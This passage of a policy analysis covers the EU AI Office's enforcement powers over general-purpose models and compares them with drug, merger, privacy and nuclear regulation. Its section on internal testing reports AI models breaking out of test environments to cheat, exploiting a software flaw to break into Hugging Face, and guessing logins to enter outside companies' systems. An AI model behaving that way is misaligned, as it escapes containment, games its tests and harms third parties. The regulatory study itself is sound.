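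Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach a model, and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. Evaluators may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while they interact with it. Their access can match that of the company's own employees. The European Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, and it came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. According to the law firm CMS, the earlier draft also covered weights and hosting infrastructure.

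The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for access. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, because a company could otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either by choosing members of the scientific panel directly or by recruiting others through an open call. Before appointing an expert, it must consider their ties to AI providers, including contracts during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. The provider can object to an expert, but the objection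 does not by itself remove them.

### Requested measures

Measures that the Commission "requests" under Article 93 are mandatory despite the wording, because it can fine a provider that fails to comply. But the Commission cannot itself switch the model off, so a company that runs its model on its own servers could keep serving European customers and accept the fine.

Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €30 billion and would lose €2 billion a year by withdrawing a model from the EU. The largest possible fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €900 million, so a single fine would cost the company less than withdrawal. The Commission could probably fine the company again if it still refused to withdraw the model, and customers might leave a provider openly defying the law. A daily penalty would be simpler, but the opening paragraph of Article 101 authorises only fines, even though the article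 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in explaining how to set the amount.

The three kinds of measure have different triggers. A compliance measure can enforce Article 53 or Article 54, which requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The European Commission's published text does not list Article 55 among the articles such a measure can enforce, even though it contains the main safety duties. If a provider has assessed its systemic risks badly, the Commission must therefore evaluate the model and request mitigation, seek a fine for the breach, or restrict the model's sale.

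The power over mitigation has the strictest conditions. The Commission must first have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level. A newspaper report or a company's own admission that a model is dangerous would not be enough.

The text sets no such precondition for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it makes the most severe measures easier to request than a safeguard. The Commission would probably still need strong evidence, because a measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and a recall is hard to justify when a safeguard would be enough. But it could request these measures in an emergency, when an evaluation would take too long.

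The implementing regulation adds an even faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the law. This power is the closest the EU has to a temporary veto over a general-purpose model, but it does not change the default rule.

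A provider would have good grounds to challenge such an order. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Commission created the power in a regulation meant to set detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures, and the provider could argue that procedural rules cannot add a new power to the Act. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

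### Fines and procedure

Commentaries disagree about the fine for ignoring an information request. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, denying access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a requested measure. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

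A single ceiling means companies gain much less from withholding evidence. If the ceiling for withholding evidence were 1 percent, the company in the earlier example would risk a fine of up to €300 million by withholding evidence of a serious breach and up to €900 million by handing it over. The Commission must still consider the gravity and duration of the offence, so a company that answers a week late is unlikely to pay anything near the maximum.

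To fine a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the Commission's file, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see some of the confidential documents. If the provider appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

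The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Stalling is risky for the company because this period restarts whenever the Commission sends a request, seeks access to a model, invites the company to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can reopen a closed case if a measure proves ineffective, if the company breaks a commitment or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

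Formal proceedings concern fines, and the Commission doesn't have to open them before it uses its other powers. It could evaluate a model and have it withdrawn without starting a fining case, or fine a company without taking action on its model.

### The requests of 2026

The first requests, in August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, cited in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, did not consider the request simple.

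Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August, and took the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints, and reports from companies that build on other firms' models, which it can use to check what providers tell it.

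The requests about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents became public in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel about the AI Office's questions on 9 October and discussed them again in Dublin on 14 October. The questions concerned security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

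*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's sources said these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

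As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, requested measure or fine under these powers. In September, the spokesman had mentioned recall only as something the Commission could do.

### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. During a test, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They did so to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model also gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed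 login details that it believed the test allowed it to use.

The Act contains several exemptions for research. According to *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models that companies use only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market, but the provider must comply once the model is on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, development and testing before a model reaches the market, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

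Lawyers who think the incidents fall outside the Act rely on these exemptions, because both incidents happened during testing. Faisal reports that Commission officials think the exemption stops protecting a company once an escaped model affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This makes sense as policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it is harder to derive from the Act's text, which defines the exemptions by the purpose and timing of the work.

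The Commission may have a better argument about the companies' risk assessments. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The breach would be the company's failure to foresee or prevent the escape, rather than the test itself. This argument is strongest for a model that was already on the market, because its provider had continuing duties under Article 55. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models the company's flagship. According to Faisal, the Anthropic incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The research exemption fits the unreleased model much better than a commercial product, though a company could still argue that the experiment was separate from the version it sold.

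Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That seems too confident even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's supply to others. They don't stop a company from running an unreleased model on its own computers, where these incidents began. A mitigation measure could perhaps require better containment, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern.

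### Staff and expertise

The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported a similar number earlier in the year, with 40 members of the office working on AI safety. These staff have to read the replies to information requests, hold dialogues with providers, test models and prepare cases that can hold up in court. The companies they supervise can assign more engineers and lawyers than that to a single reply.

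Outside experts can help with testing, but Christoph thinks too few people are both independent and qualified to assess frontier models. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission had meanwhile proposed giving the office more work, including supervising AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

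A small staff limits some powers more than others. The office can easily send the same questions to many companies, although reading the answers takes longer. A thorough evaluation takes specialists weeks or months. If the office can manage only one or two at a time, most providers will correctly expect not to be evaluated in any given year. The implementing regulation reduces the technical burden by requiring companies to provide fast and extensive access, but the office still needs people who know what to look for.

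The shortage gives the office a practical reason to prefer informal talks. The European Commission wrote in its explanation of the new powers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the technical compliance dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify. These talks can fix a problem faster than a legal case, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its behaviour or only promised to.

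Most major providers have signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while companies that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests and more detailed questions. Concentrating on non-signatories is a sensible use of the office's limited staff, but it would have directed attention away from the companies involved in the incidents of 2026, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed.

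### How far the Commission is likely to go

The record so far is consistent with a regulator that uses its milder powers first. The AI Office began with dialogues, sent general requests within a month of gaining its powers, pursued two companies over specific incidents and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, was preparing formal cases by December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it would have been unusual for the Commission to order a recall before reading the replies to its requests.

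The EU's treatment of social media companies offers some support for this reading. The Digital Services Act's risk rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that the cases made platforms take the law more seriously. The officials in charge had a larger staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases, so the comparison makes the AI Office look stronger than it is.

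There are also reasons to expect the Commission to stop well short of recall. So far it has used only information requests, the least demanding of its formal powers. Restricting a leading model would hurt businesses that depend on it and would probably anger the US government, which opposes international AI rules on the grounds that they hold back innovation. The research exemption gives the companies a serious legal defence, and the small evaluation unit limits how many cases the office can build. A provider could therefore reasonably see recall as a distant possibility, despite the September remark about it.

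Formal proceedings lead towards a fine, so the Commission could win both cases without evaluating a model or requiring any safeguards. Announcing an evaluation under Article 92 would be better evidence that it intends to control how the models are used, since it must carry out an evaluation before it can request mitigation for a systemic risk.

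## Requests for more evidence and stopped review clocks

A provider that receives an Article 91 request can keep selling its model while it writes the answer. By contrast, a new medicine under review in the EU is not yet on sale, and the regulator's questions also lead to a *stopped clock*, a pause in the legal review deadline while the applicant answers.

The process usually starts with a gap in the file. The regulator sends questions, the deadline stops running, and the company begins to pay for new research while it earns nothing from the product. It can do the work, or ask for approval on narrower terms. If neither seems worthwhile, it withdraws the application, and the regulator never has to refuse. A company will carry on if

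*p* × *V* > *A* + *D*

Here *p* is the chance of approval after the company answers, *V* is the value of approval, *A* is the cost of answering and *D* is the cost of waiting. Suppose approval of a drug would be worth €500 million and the company puts its chances at 40 percent, so the expected value of approval is €200 million. If a new trial costs €60 million and the delay costs €160 million in lost sales, the company will withdraw, even though the drug may be good.

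If the drug were already on sale, *D* would be zero or even negative, because the company would keep earning while it prepared its answer. The question would then no longer be a barrier.

### Clock stops for European medicines

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the whole EU. According to the EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, its expert committee has up to 210 active days to reach an opinion, and the clock stops once or twice during the review. The first pause usually lasts three months and the second one month. The company has some control over the delay because it proposes the length of each pause, which the committee must approve.

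The pauses often last much longer than that. Clock stops averaged 205 days in 2022 and 198 days in 2023, when 42 percent of applicants asked for extra time. The average had fallen to 159 days by 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key Achievements in 2025*. The pauses vary most for gene and cell therapies, for which *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines* gives a median of 164 days and a maximum of 1,351, nearly four years. Clock stops account for most of the difference in speed between the EMA and the American FDA. Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop* describes a study of drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 in which EMA reviews took 6 percent longer than the FDA's without the clock stops and 29 percent longer with them.

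Companies withdraw applications far more often than they receive a refusal. The European Medicines Agency's *Human Medicines in 2025* (2026) lists 104 positive opinions, 7 negative opinions and 22 withdrawn applications. Withdrawals were thus about a sixth of all outcomes, though some may have come after an opinion. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) counts only withdrawals made before an opinion and leaves out generics and other copies of existing drugs. It reports 47 failed applications between 2021 and 2025. Companies withdrew 31 of these before an opinion, and the agency's committee gave a negative opinion on the other 16. In five of those 16 cases, the company asked for a re-examination and withdrew during it, so only 11 of the 47 ended with a negative opinion and no withdrawal.

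| When the company withdrew | Applications | Days since submission |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first list of questions | 1 | 62 |
| After the first list, without answering | 9 | 135 to 497 |
| After answering the first list | 1 | 337 |
| After the second list, without answering | 10 | 291 to 739 |
| After answering the second list | 10 | 350 to 947 |

Nineteen of the 31 withdrew without answering the latest questions. Of the nine that withdrew at the first list of questions, four had not shown that their manufacturing process was reliable, a problem that usually takes longer to fix than a pause allows. Five had problems with the wording of the proposed use, which in such cases often covered more patients than the trials had. A company can solve that by accepting a narrower approval, but this reduces *V*, and some companies would rather not sell the drug at all.

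Most of these withdrawals are effectively refusals. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* (Hitsch and Seifert, 2026) covers all 330 withdrawals that the EMA published between 2006 and 2024, including requests to extend existing approvals. In 87 percent of them, the EMA's committee was not convinced that the benefits outweighed the risks. In 72 percent, the company's letter gave the agency's evaluation as the reason. But in 15 percent, the company cited marketing strategy, and 16 companies withdrew after the committee had recommended approval.

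Companies have good reasons to withdraw an application early if they expect it to fail. Pennings and colleagues suggest that a company can present a withdrawal to investors as a change of strategy, which is harder to do with a negative opinion. The EMA also publishes less about withdrawn applications than about refused ones.

The number of withdrawals alone probably overstates the effect of the clock stop. Many companies withdraw because they expect a refusal, and they know that the EMA does refuse medicines, after an average of 523 days in the 16 cases above. The pause gives them time to see that a refusal is likely and to withdraw before the agency has to issue one.

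### Two mergers that China never refused

In 2018 and 2023, American chip companies abandoned large takeovers because China had not approved them, though it had not formally refused either one. Companies must wait for approval in merger reviews, as in drug reviews, but merging companies also face a deadline because their takeover contract expires.

Qualcomm, which makes chips for phones, had agreed to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP for $44 billion. The deal needed approval in nine jurisdictions, and Guo (2018) reports in *China's Silence Sounds Death Knell for Qualcomm's NXP Deal* that only China had not approved it. Chinese law gives the regulator up to 180 days, after which the companies may go ahead if it has made no decision. In April 2018, the companies withdrew and refiled their application at the request of China's commerce ministry (Qualcomm 2018). This restarted the review, giving the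 regulator more time than the limit allowed. The companies extended their contract to 25 July, and Qualcomm agreed to pay NXP a termination fee if the approvals had not come by then.

The deadline for Qualcomm's takeover of NXP passed without a response from the Chinese regulator. Qualcomm dropped the deal and owed NXP $2 billion. A day later the regulator said that Qualcomm's latest proposals had not solved the competition problems, but that it hoped to keep talking. The application was still officially under consideration when Qualcomm withdrew, and according to Reuters' *China says still open to talks on scrapped Qualcomm-NXP takeover* (2018), the review could have run until 14 October.

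It is unclear how much of the delay was due to competition concerns. *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott, notes that the companies had seemed close to a settlement until the United States threatened new tariffs in early July. China's commerce ministry denied any connection, while Qualcomm's chief executive blamed the trade war. That December, Fortune (2018) reported a White House statement that President Xi was "open to approving" the deal if Qualcomm presented it again. If that account is accurate, politics probably mattered a good deal, since trade talks would not change the merger's effect on competition.

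In February 2022, Intel agreed to buy the Israeli chip manufacturer Tower for $5.4 billion. The contract expired on 15 August 2023, and the companies abandoned the deal the next day. Tower Semiconductor's *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023) mentions "no indications" about a required approval, which the Associated Press (2023) identified as China's. Intel paid Tower $353 million (Intel, 2023). Qualcomm had received objections to its proposals, but Tower's announcement mentions none that the companies could have tried to answer.

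By then, China's regulator no longer needed to ask companies to refile. Article 32 of the amended Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since August 2022, allows it to stop the clock by written notice if a company fails to supply required documents, if important new facts need checking, or if proposed conditions need more study and the company asks for a pause. This is more orderly than asking a company to refile, but it weakens the company's position. Qualcomm could in theory have declined to refile and forced a decision, though the regulator might well have prohibited the deal. A company cannot refuse to have the clock stopped, and Article 32 doesn't limit how long the pause can last.

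### Bard and Meta AI in Ireland

AI companies in the EU do not generally need a regulator's permission to launch a chatbot, but questions from the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) held back two major products. The DPC enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and is the lead privacy regulator for Google and Meta because both have their European headquarters in Ireland. China's filing system, in which officials can return an incomplete filing, is closer to drug approval.

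In late May 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would release its chatbot, Bard, in the EU by mid-June. According to Silicon Republic, the DPC objected that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen an impact assessment, which examines the risks of using people's data. The DPC sent detailed questions, and Google postponed the launch. Bard reached the EU on 13 July, about a month late.

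Most of the changes gave users more information, and none of those listed here concerned the underlying model. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists explanations inside the product, a revised privacy notice, a more prominent warning and additional educational material. Users could also stop Google from reviewing their conversations, and Google agreed to report back after three months, according to The Irish Times (2023). The DPC later recommended changes to how long Google kept personal information.

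Meta's delay lasted much longer. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The DPC asked it to wait, and in June Meta paused the training and put its European AI expansion on hold. Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024) reports that Meta was "disappointed". The DPC then asked the board of European privacy regulators for a common opinion, which came in December. Meta began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months after the pause.

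According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave users more notice and an easier form for objecting to the use of their posts. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and filtering the training data and the model's output. These changes went further than Google's because they affected which data Meta used and what the model could reveal. The DPC also required a report on how well the safeguards worked, due in October 2025.

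Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, as a text-only chatbot, two months before the contested training began. It could therefore offer the assistant without that training. The DPC had asked Meta to delay the training, and holding back the product as well was at least partly Meta's decision.

The DPC's accounts of both cases describe consultation and recommendations, but no formal order. But Article 58 of the GDPR allowed the DPC to demand information and to ban the use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A company that defies a ban can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The companies also had to complete an impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data, so launching with a poor one could have put them in breach from the first day.

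These powers help to explain why Google and Meta waited even though the law did not require them to seek approval. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and a ban soon after launch would have been more embarrassing than a postponement. Neither company had European users of the new service to lose. X, by contrast, was already training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' data when the DPC intervened in 2024. The DPC had to go to court before X stopped, and Fortune (2024) describes the company as having been forced to do so.

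Under a "yes" default, where a product is allowed unless the regulator bans it, a regulator's question can delay a product if the company has not yet launched it and believes a ban could follow. The company can end the delay at any time by launching, whereas the maker of an unapproved drug has to wait for approval.

Early notice may matter more than the length of the delay. LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it planned to start training its models on members' data in early November. By the time it started, it had reduced the kinds of data it would use and the period they covered, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). That is arguably a bigger concession than any Google made, and the DPC obtained it before the planned start date. But all these accounts come mainly from the DPC, which has an interest in showing that its questions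 worked.

### Why regulators like the method, and how it goes wrong

A request for evidence takes the regulator little work and is easy to reverse, since the regulator can approve the product as soon as a good answer arrives. It is also hard to challenge, because courts usually review decisions. Qualcomm, for example, had no Chinese decision to appeal. A company that still hopes for approval also has a reason not to sue the regulator.

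The same features make the method easy to abuse. A regulator that refuses a product normally has to explain why, but one that keeps asking questions can hold the product back for reasons it would never put in writing. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide out of the United States by repeatedly requesting more evidence. An official who wanted leverage in a trade dispute could hold back a product the same way, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the requests are motivated by safety or trade.

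Another drawback is that nobody learns what the law requires. The DPC decided that LinkedIn's changes made further intervention unnecessary for the time being, but added that it "has not approved, or found compliant" the training. LinkedIn could proceed, but a competitor with a similar plan would have little guidance on whether it was lawful.

The 2023 talks with Google produced better notices but did not settle whether the company had complied with any duty to assess privacy risks before it developed PaLM 2, the model that powered Bard at the time. The Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into that question in September 2024, fourteen months after Bard's European launch.

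Companies can also respond to requests for evidence with large amounts of documentation. Months after Bard's launch, the DPC was still working through documentation that it called "voluminous and evolving". The EMA is harder to satisfy this way because so many of its objections concern experiments, and better writing cannot fix a badly designed trial. Among the 31 withdrawn applications, it found fault with the design of the studies in 23 cases and with the evidence that the drug worked in 20. An AI regulator would probably learn more by asking for a test that its own staff could repeat than for a longer risk assessment.

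### Limits on pauses and deemed approval

The EMA has tried to shorten its clock stops. Since July 2024 it has demanded stronger reasons for extensions, and its committees now discuss every request. The average pause in 2025 was 46 days shorter than at the peak in 2022. Pink Sheet's *EMA's Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* reports that companies that did not get extra time still answered by the deadline, and that none withdrew. These early results suggest that some of the earlier delay was unnecessary. But a company with a real gap in its evidence, such as an unfinished manufacturing study, may have to withdraw and start again.

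The European Medicines Agency is also training assessors to concentrate on key questions and drop the "nice-to-haves", according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). This saves everyone time, but risks dropping a question that seemed unimportant and would have exposed a serious fault.

A stricter safeguard is to limit the *number* of pauses. The EMA normally allows one or two, although some applications have had more. After the last pause, the regulator has to decide on the evidence it has, and will probably refuse if it is still in doubt. A firm limit therefore turns some hidden refusals into open ones, which a company can challenge and the public can read about. It also leads the regulator to reject some good products that needed only one more round of answers.

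Under *deemed approval*, the rule for American drugs when Kelsey joined the FDA, a missed deadline counts as approval. Qualcomm received US antitrust clearance under a version of this rule in April 2018, when a waiting period expired. The rule prevents a regulator from blocking a project by not responding, but it can also let a dangerous product reach the market because the regulator was short of staff.

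Deemed approval protects companies only if the regulator cannot freely stop or restart the clock. China's merger law contained a deemed-approval rule throughout Qualcomm's long wait, but the request to refile made it useless. If the regulator can never stop the clock, however, a company might win approval by withholding evidence until time runs out. A sensible compromise is to allow a pause only for a specific missing item and to resume the clock when it arrives. The regulator then has to spend time writing down what is missing, but this gives the company something to contest.

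Publishing the record of withdrawn applications is easier. In the EU, the company's withdrawal letter becomes public, and an assessment report normally follows within three months. There is no report if the company withdraws before the committee has discussed its first questions. Companies could therefore withdraw early to avoid embarrassment, but only one of the 31 in Pennings and colleagues' study left that early. According to press releases, it did so for commercial reasons after another firm had bought it.

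## Conditional approval and mandated safeguards

A regulator that still has doubts after asking all its questions can approve the product with conditions. The company may go ahead, at least in part, if it builds a safeguard, stays within a limit or produces the missing evidence by a set date.

To write a usable condition, the regulator first identifies a claim in the safety case that the company has not proved. It then names the measure or evidence still needed, sets a deadline, and chooses a test for whether the company has met the condition. It must also decide in advance what happens if the company misses the deadline, so that the condition can be enforced.

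British nuclear regulators had a doubt of this kind in 2011 about the EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA hoped to build in Britain. The design has four separate sets of safety equipment, each able to shut down and cool the reactor on its own. The companies had not shown that a burst pipe would not flood more than one set. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012), their new analysis assumed that certain pipes would leak rather than break completely, and the regulators disagreed. When the companies assumed a complete break, they found several systems that could flood more than one set. They made three design changes, including replacing seven hand-operated valves with motorised ones, and the regulators then closed the issue.

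The flooding question was a *hold point*, a condition that the company must meet before it can take the next step. Other conditions, such as a cap on a drug's dose, limit how a product operates for as long as it is in use. A regulator can also require evidence after release, such as a larger trial of a medicine already on sale.

When a company fails to meet one of these conditions, the regulator's task depends on the type of condition. At a hold point, the regulator doesn't need to act, and the product stays at its current stage. If a company breaks an operating limit, the regulator first has to detect the breach. If the company fails to deliver evidence after release, the regulator has to take away something that customers already have.

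### The EPR's 31 issues

In 2007, EDF and AREVA submitted the EPR reactor design to Britain's Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary process in which regulators examine a design before construction begins. The assessment had a deadline of mid-2011, set mainly by national energy policy, but World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* reports that about halfway through it became clear that some technical questions would still be open at the deadline.

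The *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010), from the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive (which then included the nuclear regulator), let regulators give a design "interim" acceptance if they were largely content with it and believed the designer could resolve every remaining issue. The designer had to submit a plan for each issue, setting out the work required and how long it would take. A design with an unacceptable shortfall would not receive even interim acceptance.

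The EPR received its interim acceptance on 14 December 2011, with a list of 31 unresolved issues. They included dropped loads, the storage of spent fuel and the lessons of the Fukushima accident that March. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) stated that the regulator did not intend to allow safety-related construction of the reactor and its surrounding buildings until the companies had dealt with all 31 issues.

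Before an issue could be closed, the regulator's staff had to confirm in writing that the companies had submitted everything they had promised, answered every technical question and identified every necessary design change. A separate panel then challenged the staff's conclusion and made the final decision. The panel closed the first issue on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December, and full acceptance followed on 13 December. The regulators accepted 82 design changes over the whole assessment, 54 of which the companies proposed in that last year.

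This worked mainly because construction could not start until the issues were closed. The acceptance itself had no legal force, but a company building a nuclear power station in Britain needs a site licence, and then a further consent before it pours the first structural concrete for any building important to nuclear safety. The regulators tied the 31 issues to that consent. The company planning the first British EPR, at Hinkley Point C, had been pressing for early answers so it could proceed with engineering and contracts. It got its site licence in November 2012 but still could not begin construction.

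Delay therefore hurt the companies far more than the public. EDF and AREVA revised some of their delivery dates during 2012, which put nobody at risk because the reactor had not been built. They also paid the regulator's entire bill, around £32 million. They had another reason to agree, because changing a valve in a drawing is much cheaper than changing it in a finished building.

But the regulators had granted interim acceptance only after satisfying themselves that the companies could resolve all 31 issues, so closing every one is less impressive than it sounds. They also left less critical findings for the construction and testing stages. A hold point does not guarantee that anyone will finish the work. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor also received interim acceptance, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that its assessment was then on hold until the design had a customer.

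### Medicines approved on early evidence

Drug regulators often have to enforce a condition after they have approved a drug. Under *accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease before it has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The company needs to show only that the drug affects an earlier measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a *confirmatory trial*. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. The EU has had a similar scheme since 2006, called conditional marketing authorisation.

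*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, from the patient advocacy and research group Friends of Cancer Research, gives the broadest American count. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers only cancer treatments. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* covers the European scheme's first decade, and *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), covers more recent cancer drugs.

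| Approvals | Total | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, all diseases, June 1992 to December 2024 | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 |
| US, cancer, granted 1992–2022, as of August 2024 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| EU, all diseases, 2006 to June 2016 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| EU, cancer, granted 2017–2022, as of March 2025 | 26 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

The FDA's open approvals are not necessarily late, since it had granted 87 of the 110 within the previous five years. Of the 234 approvals that had reached an outcome, 81 percent ended in full approval.

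Many of the trials ran late, though. HCPLive describes a study of 100 American confirmatory trials that companies had completed, or should have completed, by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, found 24 overdue requirements at the start of 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, and the worst was almost five years late.

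Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list a due date for each European cancer drug, which distinguishes the slow cases from those not yet due. Ten of the 14 open cases had not reached their final deadline. Leaving out the two withdrawn drugs, 13 had reached their final deadline by the end of March 2025. Three of those had converted before the deadline, six had converted between about seven and fifteen months after it, and four were still conditional. The companies behind the six later conversions may have delivered their results on time, since the agency needs some months to review them.

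In the scheme's first decade, about 70 percent of the obligations needed no extension, according to BioPharm International. The EU did not revoke or suspend any conditional authorisation in those ten years, either because the early judgments were very good or because the regulator was reluctant to reverse them.

Completing a required trial does not always supply the evidence that was missing when approval was granted. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, cite a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. A third of those that later received full approval had not been shown to lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life. The FDA also gave full approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after the confirmatory trial missed its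 main goal. Parents and patient groups valued smaller improvements that the trial was not designed to test. Regulators may have good reasons to relax a test after seeing the result, but a company that expects them to do so has less reason to take the test seriously.

### Makena

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the American market for 12 years without proof that it helped babies. In the original trial, 37 percent of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on a placebo, according to Pink Sheet. The FDA approved the drug in February 2011 on the assumption that later births would mean healthier babies, and required the company to test that assumption in a second trial.

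The second trial, which enrolled 1,708 women, found no benefit to newborns and did not reproduce the effect on early births. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval.

Selling Makena had probably made it harder to test. American doctors already used it as standard treatment, and only 23 percent of the women in the second trial were from the United States. The manufacturer, Covis, later blamed the result partly on this low share, arguing that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk. At the hearing on the drug's withdrawal, the patient representative said that if a trial might give her a placebo while the drug was on sale, she would "find a way to get it."

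The company asked for that hearing nine days after the FDA's proposal. The agency took ten months to agree and another 14 to hold it, while sales continued. The expert committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). Covis offered to limit the drug to women at higher risk while it ran another study. FDA staff replied that a new trial would probably take ten years or more. They also argued that a placebo trial was not feasible while the drug remained approved (FDA, 2022, *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena*). The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market while another study was done.

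The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 30 months after first proposing the withdrawal. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that the agency refused a final request for time to let patients finish treatment and to use up remaining stock.

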